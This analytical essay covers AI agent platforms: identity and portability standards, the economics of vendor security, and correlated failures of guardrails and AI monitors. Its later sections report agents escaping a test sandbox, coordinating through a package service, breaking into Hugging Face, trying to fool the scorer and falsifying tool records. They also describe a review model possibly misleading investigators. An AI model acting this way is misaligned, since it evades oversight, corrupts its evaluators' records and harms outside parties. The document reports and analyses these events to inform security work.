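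### Work on agent identity and evidence in 2026

Standards bodies have started with identity. The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues is part of the same effort and comes from a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. Its most useful result may therefore be a working demonstration that other companies can copy.

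*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was due to present the feedback and NIST's next steps at a conference in November. NIST also requested information on the security of AI agents. In its submission on that subject, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, asked for guidance towards practical standards and warned that burdensome rules would make teams cut corners. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* describes the foundation's proposals, which include a way for one platform to accept another's proof of a program's identity.

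The NHI Mgmt Group says delegation through several agents remains unsolved. Suppose a shopper asks a support agent for a refund, and the support agent passes the request to a billing agent, which calls the payment tool. The payment gateway needs to verify that the shopper's request authorised this refund and that neither agent expanded it. If the agents run on different platforms, both platforms must record the chain of authority in a form the gateway accepts.

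The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, took on two relevant efforts in 2026. One was Agent Name Service, which joined in November. Rudra (2026) writes in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that the service lets agents prove who they are, much as a domain name and certificate do for a website. An agent could keep this name when it moves between clouds. The name shows that a message came from the retailer's refund agent, but not that the agent should have sent it.

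The other project, TRACE, uses features of the processor to produce a signed record of the software an agent ran on, the policies in force and the tools it used. The Linux Foundation announced in August that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security firm OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute had developed it. An auditor could check the record without trusting the platform's own account, and the customer could take it to another cloud. The record would prove that the $500 rule was in force, but not that $500 was the right limit. Amazon and Google are not among the developers, so TRACE's value to their cloud customers depends on whether the two companies adopt it.

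### Why a platform may let developers leave

Varian offers one explanation for why AWS gave away Cedar even though it gains from lock-in. In his account, a company's value equals its share of a market times the market's total value. A platform with 60 per cent of a market worth 100 has 60. If an open standard doubles the market's value and cuts the platform's share to 40 per cent, the platform has 80.

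Xie's model, in which developers invest less if they expect the platform to change its terms later, offers another. It has five steps:

1. The original platform commits to an exit right. It decides how much of a developer's setup and track record the developer may take away, and how reliable the accompanying evidence will be.
2. A second platform announces how much of an imported record it will recognise.
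3. Developers decide how much to invest in workflows, tool connections and testing.
4. The original platform sees what they have built and sets its fees, or changes how much work it sends them.
5. Each developer stays, leaves or uses both platforms.

The order matters because the platform cannot credibly promise its later fees. In the basic version, it raises them until each developer is just as well off staying as leaving. Developers foresee this, so they base their investment only on what they could earn elsewhere. A stronger exit right raises that amount, so they invest more.

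A simple example with invented numbers shows why the platform may gain. Each unit of investment creates 10 of value, and investing e units costs e²/2 in total, so each unit costs more than the last. A developer that could keep r per unit by leaving will invest r units, and the platform gets the remaining 10 − r per unit.

| Developer keeps per unit (r) | Units invested | Platform's profit | Developer's gain | Total |
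|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

With almost no exit right, the platform takes most of the value, but the total is small. Raising the exit right, r, from 2 to 5 increases the platform's profit from 16 to 25. Raising it to 8 would increase the total further, but the platform's profit would fall, so it stops at 5. Xie adds that the platform also captures a second benefit, because a good payment or identity agent makes other agents on the platform more useful.

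These figures leave out the costs of moving. To find whether a platform opens too little or too much for society, Xie compares the social gain from slightly more portability with the platform's own gain. The difference is

N·r′(p)·e(p) + (1 − ω)·T′(p) − D′(p),

where N is the number of developers, p is the strength of the exit right, and the dashes mark the effect of a small increase in it. The first term is the extra income developers keep. The second concerns business the platform loses to rivals, T, and counts only the part that someone else gains, since a share ω is real waste. The last term, D, covers duplicated systems, fragmentation and security harm that the platform does not bear.

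The platform is too closed if the sum is positive at every level of p, because it treats other people's gains as losses, and too open if the sum is always negative. In the numerical example, moving from r = 2 to r = 5 raises the total by 19.5 and the platform's profit by 9. If the move also caused 25 of harm to people whose data leaked in transit, the platform would still choose it, but society would lose 5.5.

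An exit right is also worth little unless another platform accepts the exported records. Exporting records costs the first platform money and accepting them costs the second, so each may wait for the other. Xie shows that both can stay closed even when both would gain from opening. An agreement to recognise each other's records could solve this, and a standards body could make such an agreement cheaper. Legal duties to let customers switch, such as those in the European Union's Data Act, address the export of records more directly than their acceptance.

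The model is theoretical, and Xie does not fit its parameters to any real platform. It is about developers who sell agents, but a retailer deciding how much to spend on policies faces a similar choice. If the retailer expects the platform to raise prices once 400 policies are in place, it may write only a few broad ones. Portability could make detailed policies a safer investment, and so improve security before any customer switches platforms.

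A cap on future fees would also protect such investments, but Xie notes that a long-term promise about fees or assigned work could stop a platform from responding to higher costs or dropping a faulty agent. With an exit right, the platform can still block an agent it considers dangerous, and the developer can take its records elsewhere if it thinks the platform is abusing that power.

### Whether moving makes agents less safe

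Platforms can object, with some justification, that portability creates danger. A good safety record may describe a model that the developer has since replaced. An exported file may contain passwords. A rule may also change meaning on the new platform, as the refund limit could in several ways.

Outdated records are most dangerous when a platform reduces them to a single score. Xie proposes that each record state the task, the agent's version and scope of authority, the testing method and the date. The new platform could then accept evidence of how the current version handles refunds and ignore a two-year-old result for answering emails. But more reliable evidence also makes leaving more attractive, so the original platform might respond by offering a weaker exit right.

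Credentials should not move between platforms. The customer can export the rules and a list of the systems each agent needs, create new keys on the new platform, and cancel the old keys once the last session on the old platform has ended. 3h4x lists AgentCore's credential store among the parts that cannot leave AWS, but for security this is the least regrettable kind of lock-in. The customer has to do some work, and users may have to give their consent again. The greater risk comes while both platforms are running, because both sets of keys work and an attacker can try either platform, which is a reason to keep that period short.

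Because rules can change meaning when they move to a new gateway, the customer should test them before they control real money. The new gateway can first record its decisions while the old one still enforces its own, and a person can review every disagreement. The customer should focus on calls that the old gateway refused and the new one would allow, because staff will report most of the calls that the new one wrongly refuses.

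These precautions cost money and still leave some risk, which belongs in the switching cost along with the $300,000. Suppose the retailer still faces a 5 per cent chance of a $400,000 mistake, an expected loss of $20,000. If the new gateway would prevent $150,000 of fraud a year, the retailer would save $450,000 over three years against a total cost of $320,000, so it should still move. If the gateway would prevent only $105,000 a year, the three-year saving of $315,000 would cover the original $300,000 but not the added risk, so the retailer should stay.

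The objection therefore supports limiting what customers export and checking what they import. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the text of a customer's own rules or the log of its agents' actions. A customer that had to leave quickly without the rules and log, perhaps because the platform was breached, would have to rewrite its rules from memory and could not test them against past requests.

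## Whether a vendor invests less in security once customers are captured

A retailer that would have to spend $300,000 to leave its agent platform may stay even if a rival's guardrails become better, so the vendor could save money by neglecting its own. This argument has four premises: security costs the vendor money, customers cannot easily judge its quality, most losses from an attack fall on someone other than the vendor, and locked-in customers do not leave.

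### A vendor with 1,000 customers

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of an incident that costs the customer $2 million. Spending $5 million a year on security would cut that chance to 1 per cent, which would prevent ten incidents a year on average and save customers $20 million. The vendor and its customers would together be $15 million a year better off.

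The vendor, however, compares the $5 million with what neglect would cost it. Each customer is worth $100,000 to the vendor. If neglect would drive away 10 per cent of them, the vendor would lose $10 million, so it invests. If lock-in cuts the loss to 2 per cent of customers, the vendor would lose only $2 million, so it doesn't invest. Making the vendor liable for a quarter of the avoidable losses would add $5 million to the cost of neglect, for a total of $7 million, and the vendor would again have reason to invest.

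| Situation | Vendor saves by investing | Investment costs | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect drives away 10% of customers | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Lock-in cuts this to 2% | $2 million | $5 million | No |
| Lock-in, with liability for a quarter of avoidable losses | $7 million | $5 million | Yes |

The example assumes the vendor cannot charge for the improvement. Each customer's expected loss falls by $20,000 a year, so a customer that knew this and bore the whole loss would pay up to $20,000 more for hosting. The vendor could cover its expense by raising the price by just over $5,000, and lock-in would not prevent it from doing so. Lock-in therefore does the most damage when customers cannot see the improvement or when other people bear the loss.

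### Too little quality, or too much

Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist may supply too little or too much quality, even if customers can see how good the product is. If a monopolist charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price after an improvement only by what the improvement is worth to its most hesitant customer, or that customer will leave. The benefit to society depends on the improvement's total value to all customers.

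Suppose a better gateway would cost a platform with ten customers $600 a month. The customers value the improvement at $100 each on average, but the most hesitant one, a small shop with little to protect, values it at $40. The platform can raise its price by only $40 without losing that customer, which would bring in $400. That is less than the gateway would cost, so the platform does not make the improvement, even though it is worth $1,000 to the customers in total.

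Now suppose the hesitant customer is a bank that will use agents only if they are very secure. It values the improvement at $100, while the average is $40. If the other customers value hosting enough to accept a $100 price rise, the platform collects $1,000 from its ten customers for an improvement worth $400 to them. A platform may be in this position while trying to win cautious customers. Once they are locked in, the customers still free to leave may care little about security.

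In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang model a monopolist that releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

In Spence's model, customers know what they are buying. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain what can happen when they don't. The same reasoning applies to permission gateways. Suppose half of the gateways on sale are good, worth 30 to a customer and costing 22 to supply, and half are bad, worth 10 and costing 5. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value of 20. Suppliers of good gateways would lose at least 2 on each sale, so they leave the market. Customers then know that only bad gateways remain and will pay at most 10. Good gateways disappear without any lock-in, even though customers value them at more than they cost to supply.

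### A model provider and the firms that use it

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
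2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Investing in safety here means collecting examples for training. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the number of examples the provider collects and k is the number the firm adds. With perfect training, the cost would be a. The second part is the extra cost of accidents, which grows with b and falls faster with training when β is higher. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help a firm less than its own do.

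In the basic model, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to prevent them, because firms will pay more for a safer product. But it invests before negotiating the fees, and the negotiation leaves part of the benefit with the firms. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

For example, suppose ten firms each want the equivalent of 100 of their own examples. Each example costs a firm $16 to collect and the provider $1. If ρ is 0.5, the number of a firm's own examples that the provider's can replace is the square root of the number the provider collects, so 1,600 replace 40. If the provider receives half of the firms' savings through a subscription fee, it collects 1,600 examples. Each firm then adds 60, and the total cost is $11,200. The total cost would be lowest, at $9,600, if the provider collected 6,400 examples and each firm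 added 20.

The firms reach the same level of safety either way because they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so the provider's underinvestment wastes $1,600 but causes no extra accidents. Customers of an agent platform often cannot compensate in this way. For example, a retailer can write stricter refund rules but cannot repair a weakness in the barrier between its agents and another customer's.

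Competition pushes the firms in the opposite direction, toward fewer accidents. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole gains much less. If doubling the examples halves the accident costs, Tsoy's formulas imply that ten firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for twice as many examples as would maximise industry profit. Their products aren't necessarily too safe, because industry profit and the model's main measure of welfare both leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

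More competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that fund safety investment. A provider with more bargaining power invests more in safety because it keeps more of the benefit. This conflicts with the idea that a vendor will neglect captive customers, but the result depends on firms recognising a safer model and paying more for it.

Tsoy's model has only one provider, so a firm that dislikes the provider's AI model can only go without it. The analysis therefore cannot compare captive customers with customers who are free to switch. It also assumes that the firms are alike, and it covers ordinary errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks such as a shared failure that hits every customer of an agent platform on the same day.

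### Rivalry and the speed of security patches

Software companies provide some direct evidence, because researchers can measure how long each takes to fix a flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared. It found that a vendor's patching time depended on how many direct rivals, and how many vendors in other markets, had the same flaw.

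*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, estimated that competition for customers brought patches forward by 52 days on average, and that the threat of disclosure brought them forward by about another 24 days. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw from it and exploit it in products that other vendors have not yet patched.

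Disclosure puts pressure on vendors to fix flaws even when their customers cannot leave. Agent platforms share many components, such as the software that handles MCP requests, so a patch from one platform could disclose a flaw in the others and force them to patch quickly. This pressure would not help with flaws in a gateway that only one platform uses.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different conclusion about web browsers, which are free and so compete on quality. Jo first built a model in which some users are loyal and never switch. Each vendor's level of security is

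s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ],

where B is the share of users who are loyal, n is the number of vendors, a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing, because nobody can leave and security attracts no new users. Investment is highest with two vendors and then falls as more enter, since each has less to gain. With eight vendors it is about a third lower than with two.

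In this model, loyal users also reduce each vendor's security. It is 29 per cent lower when half of all users are loyal than when none are, and 68 per cent lower when 90 per cent are loyal. Of the models discussed here, this one is closest to the argument about captured customers.

Jo then examined 586 browser flaws that researchers had reported between 2007 and 2016. Vendors took 100 days on average to release a patch, and about 5 days less with each fewer competitor in the market. The benefit of having fewer competitors was weaker for dominant browsers. In one of Jo's two statistical methods, vendors of browsers with more than half the market took longer to release patches when they had fewer rivals. Only about 50 of the flaws were in such browsers, and the other method showed no clear effect. About three-quarters of all the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the study is largely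 about one company. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, repeated the analysis with data from 2009 to 2018 and reached the same overall conclusion.

The two sets of results are compatible if a few strong rivals are enough to keep a vendor attentive to security. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software, while Jo studied a market that always had at least four browsers. Neither studied customers who would have to rewrite 400 policies to switch vendors.

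Patching speed matters more now than it did in either period. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working attack within nine hours of a critical flaw becoming public. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Hosted security has an advantage here because a cloud vendor can install a fix for all its customers at once, but those customers have to wait if the vendor is slow.

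### Whether customers notice and leave

Hospitals are a useful comparison because patients have many choices in some areas and few in others. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang studied about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (2012). They found more breaches in areas with more competition. Going from five equal-sized hospitals to four was associated with about 25 per cent fewer breaches. They suggest that competing hospitals spend money on things patients can see, such as comfortable rooms, and save on data protection, which patients can't see.

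The result may be weaker evidence than it seems about how careful each hospital is with security. If every hospital had the same chance of a breach, an area with four hospitals would average 20 per cent fewer breaches than an area with five. Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for the number of beds and population size, and other versions of their analysis gave results in the same direction, but these adjustments may not fully remove the effect of having fewer hospitals.

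Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, examined whether patients leave after a breach by comparing hospitals that had suffered breaches with similar hospitals that had not, 761 in all. A single breach made no difference in the short term. Over three years, repeated breaches reduced outpatient visits and admissions in competitive areas, but had no significant effect where patients had little choice of hospital.

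This supports the premise that captive customers stay. It also suggests that customers with a choice react slowly, and only after failures become public. Surveys that Kwon and Johnson cite show a similar gap between intentions and behaviour. In one, 57 per cent of people said they would want a new healthcare provider if theirs lost their records. In another, 71 per cent said they rarely left a provider after a breach, and two-thirds of those said it was too hard to find another with comparable services.

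A vendor can also respond to a breach by repairing its image. *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) found that hospitals that had had a breach spent 64 per cent more a year on advertising than otherwise similar hospitals. The advertising may help them keep patients without making patient records safer.

### The flaw in Microsoft's sign-in software

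The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack exploited a weakness that a Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, had found years earlier. ProPublica reported Harris's account in June 2024. The weakness was in Active Directory Federation Services, a program that let employees sign in once to use nearly everything they needed, including cloud services. Customers ran the program on their own servers, and an attacker who broke into one could copy a secret key and forge passes for any employee's cloud account. These passes also bypassed multi-factor authentication and left few traces.

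Harris reported the problem to the Microsoft team that handles security flaws. The team declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server. Harris then proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a permanent fix.

Harris says a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but gave several reasons not to do this. A public warning could alert attackers. Federal employees would have to sign in twice and could not use their required smart cards for the second step. That might alienate the government just as Microsoft was competing for a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft would also lose an advantage over Okta, a rival whose customers already had to sign in twice. Harris recalls the manager calling the choice "a business decision, not a technical one".

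The security firm CyberArk publicly disclosed the weakness in 2017, and researchers at Mandiant, another security firm, released tools for exploiting it in 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. The hackers had used the weakness to steal data from several agencies, including the one that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. Microsoft later developed a way to detect such attacks but sold it as part of a paid product.

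Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. CyberArk's researchers give this some support, saying experts from other companies were dismissive too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the hackers had used the technique in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor, but three former colleagues remember his complaints from the time.

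The Microsoft case is consistent with the premise that most losses fall on others, but captured customers alone don't explain it, because Microsoft was behind Amazon in cloud computing and was trying hard to win business. Former employees told ProPublica that managers earned promotions for new features, not for fixing flaws. Customers could see convenience but not security, so competition rewarded convenience.

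Lock-in still mattered, because it made winning the early race more valuable. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former managers, said that customers tend to keep such a product forever, so a company that loses that race finds it hard to recover. A vendor may therefore neglect security before it has captured any customers, in order to capture them sooner, and agent platforms are now in a similar race.

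### The Secure Future Initiative and what a large vendor can lose

Microsoft began a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative after the theft of government emails. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer a year, that would be about $6.2 billion, so the premise that security is expensive seems sound.

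According to Microsoft's fourth progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods now cover 99.97 per cent of user-device combinations at the company, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft has also cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources and removed 1.4 million unused apps.

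These figures come from Microsoft itself and count work completed, not attacks prevented. Most of them describe Microsoft's own systems, so customers benefit only indirectly. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* doubts the company's claim that this is the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft did not stop developing its main products as it had for an earlier security drive. The article does consider the company sincere about improving. Still, the programme shows that a vendor with many locked-in customers may invest heavily in security after public failures and government criticism.

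Size can also encourage investment, because much security work costs about the same however many customers it protects. In the worked example, a vendor with 1,000 customers that would lose only 2 per cent of them through neglect has no reason to spend $5 million on security. At the same loss rate, a vendor with more than 2,500 customers does, because it would lose over 50 customers worth $100,000 each. Arora and colleagues found in 2005 that vendors with 10 per cent higher sales of a product patched it about two and a half days sooner. But if the larger vendor also has a stronger hold on its customers, the two effects may cancel out. A vendor with 4,000 customers that would lose only 0.5 per cent of them would save $2 million by spending $5 million.

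A large vendor also suffers directly from some attacks. The SolarWinds hackers broke into Microsoft as well as its customers. If a platform could lose $1 billion from a failure of its central systems, reducing the yearly chance of that failure by half a percentage point would justify spending $5 million a year, even if no customer ever left. The vendor therefore has a good reason to protect the keys and barriers its whole business depends on, but less reason to fix a weak default that harms one customer at a time.

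Even very public security failures may not hurt a vendor much. Microsoft's share price rose 106 per cent between the discovery of the SolarWinds attack and ProPublica's article, mostly because of the company's success in cloud computing and AI. The price might have risen further without the attack, but Microsoft's customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

### Whether public tests make quality visible

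A public test can weaken the premise that customers cannot judge security. Microsoft's antivirus improved while independent laboratories were publishing its scores, for example.

A test of platform guardrails would run the same agent on several platforms, give it the same planted instructions and count the harmful actions that got through. It would also need to count the legitimate actions that each platform blocked, since a gateway that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A test of how well agents behave would not measure the guardrails, because a careful agent and a reckless one could get different scores behind the same gateway.

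A good test would mainly influence customers who have not yet chosen a platform. Suppose a bad score makes the vendor in the worked example lose 40 new customers a year, each worth $100,000. Investing in security would then save the vendor $4 million in new business and $2 million from existing customers, more than the $5 million cost. Locked-in customers also benefit if the vendor gives old and new customers the same guardrails. The effect fades as the market matures and there are fewer new customers to win.

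### Liability as an incentive

Liability gives the vendor a reason to invest in security even when customers can neither judge security nor leave, because the vendor has to pay when an attack succeeds. The vendor in the worked example needs another $3 million of savings to justify the investment, so liability for just over 15 per cent of the $20 million in avoidable losses would be enough. Liability can also cover suppliers and shoppers, who have no contract with the platform and could not have chosen a better one.

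The vendor will respond only to losses it expects to pay for. If victims can prove the platform's fault in only two out of five cases, liability for a quarter of the losses costs it $2 million instead of $5 million. Its total saving from investing then falls to $4 million, so it no longer invests. Fault may be hard to prove when the model, the gateway and the customer's own rules all contributed to an incident. The platform also holds many of the records, and liability could give it a reason to keep fewer of them unless the law requires logs.

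A vendor could accept some liability voluntarily. Akerlof considered guarantees one remedy for markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. If a platform promised to pay a quarter of each $2 million loss, the promise would cost it an average of $5,000 a year per customer if the annual chance of an incident were 1 per cent, and $10,000 if it were 2 per cent. Because the promise costs a safer platform less, it gives customers evidence of security that advertising does not.

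In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents increase investment in safety, and so do minimum standards if they are strict enough to matter. But both can reduce profits, and very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market. Governments can also set standards as buyers. According to ProPublica, President Biden ordered in January 2025 that software companies prove they follow secure development practices before selling to federal agencies, but he left enforcement to the next administration.

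Making a platform fully liable could make its customers less careful. A retailer that expected the platform to repay every fraudulent refund would have little reason to set a sensible limit or check its rules. If the platform paid only a quarter of the losses, the retailer would still have good reason to do both.

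## When the agent, its guardrails and its servers share one supplier

A vendor that spends heavily on security can still leave customers exposed if one fault defeats several of its protections or affects many customers at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is more likely when guardrails share a model, a set of keys or a server, and a single supplier often provides all three.

### Two checks that miss the same attacks

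Suppose a filter and a second check each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1 per cent. In practice two checks often stumble on the same cases. The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same actions. If each check misses a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. If the first check misses an action, the second also misses it 55 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent.

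| Correlation (ρ) | Share that both checks miss | Out of 10,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for checks with different miss rates:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

A customer could use the correlation between two checks' misses to choose a second check. Suppose the first check misses 10 per cent of what it should catch. The platform's own second check misses 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.3, and an outside firm's misses 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.05. Either pair lets through about 2.5 per cent. The outside check misses four times as much as the platform's second check, but its misses are less correlated with the first check's, which almost makes up for the difference.

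Anything two checks share tends to raise ρ. Two filters built on one model may misread the same sentence, and two models trained on the same examples may miss the same kind of attack. Anyone who steals a key to both systems can defeat both. Staff who misunderstand a threat will probably build that misunderstanding into everything they make. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that even separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though using several versions still made systems much more reliable on average.

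They recommend making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. In the best case, ρ becomes negative and two checks that each miss 10 per cent never miss the same action. One supplier can do some of this itself. A filter that reads text and a rule that compares 900 with 500 fail for different reasons even if AWS sells both, though they may still share keys, servers and staff.

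### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied similar reasoning to whole populations of computers. They argued that Windows had become a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop, so a worm that could infect one Windows computer could infect nearly all of them. Spare copies protect against random breakdowns, they wrote, but not against an attack that works on every copy. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also warned that Microsoft could use security to lock customers in, for example with an email program that would exchange messages only with Microsoft's own server. The trade association that published the paper had campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases, though it maintained that the experts had reached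 their conclusions independently.

Schneier, one of the seven, later found flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, updates and other software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires money and expertise, and one system locked down by experts can be safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Having two systems adds little variety but gives attackers two sets of flaws to look for. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, describes the same tradeoff, in which diversity lowers the risk of one catastrophe but adds points of failure.

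How much the last objection matters depends on how the suppliers are combined. If a retailer splits its agents between two unrelated platforms, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails rises to 1.99 per cent, while the chance that both fail drops to 0.01 per cent. If every request must instead pass two guardrails, an attacker has to get past both, and the second guardrail creates a new way in only if it holds passwords or permissions of its own.

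The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that a workshop of experts advised it to go ahead. A single configuration built by specialists would remove the mistakes that individual administrators make. The experts believed these mistakes were the most common openings for attack, though they had no data to confirm it. They expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the shared software, so they also wanted tools that automatically vary each copy. They warned that anyone who breaks the layer that divides a server into virtual machines controls every virtual machine running on it. Agent platforms rely on such a layer for isolation.

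The same pattern probably applies to agents. A shared default helps most while customers' own mistakes are the easiest way for attackers to get in. As those mistakes become rarer, a flaw in the default matters more.

### Do AI monitors share blind spots?

Many guardrails now use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture. It also found more overlap in mistakes between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as models become more capable. A customer that buys the best agent and the best monitor may therefore get two products that miss similar problems.

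Buying the monitor from another company may help less than this suggests. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models, drawn from 15 open-weight models, to judge the same statements, and counted the false ones that both accepted. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal signals. With the first, choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the second, that share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9 per cent) than for models from the same family (8.4 per cent). Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong on its own.

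These models judged fixed statements rather than watching an agent that someone was trying to hijack. An attacker looks for cases that both models get wrong, so average figures may understate the danger. Adding more monitors may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

A monitor that runs the same model as the agent can still be useful if it works separately. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output but catch the same errors when they appear to come from someone else. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5 per cent. A second copy of the model that reviews the agent's action as someone else's work should therefore catch some mistakes that the agent would miss.

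### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. Many of the agents could install software through an internal package service.

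Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the package service as a message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

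The barriers that separated agents from each other and from the internet both depended on the package service, so agents that learned to misuse it got past both.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents overloaded the package service on 4 July, and OpenAI secured it and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own tools and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

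The incident shows that a capable developer's isolation can fail, and that agents can search for gaps persistently and share what they find. It is much weaker evidence of how often commercial platforms fail. Customers' agents normally run with filters and instructions that these agents lacked, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, which rents out computing power, through a weakness in that application. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held.

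### When a vendor judges its own agent

When a guardrail flags an agent from the same vendor, it produces evidence against the vendor's own product. The vendor may then set the guardrail to flag less often, or describe an incident too favorably, without intending to deceive. Customers have trouble noticing either if the vendor also keeps the logs.

After the break-in, OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run. Preliminary experiments suggested that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result may well be right, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. But OpenAI chose the test, ran it on its own agents and already knew what had gone wrong.

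Outside investigators can find what a company's account leaves out. OpenAI reports that the agents' attempts to falsify their tool records never affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small tests. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different logs.

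These investigators still depended on OpenAI. It supplied the data, could remove confidential details from their report and gave them about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the model to analyse transcripts that were too long to read, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

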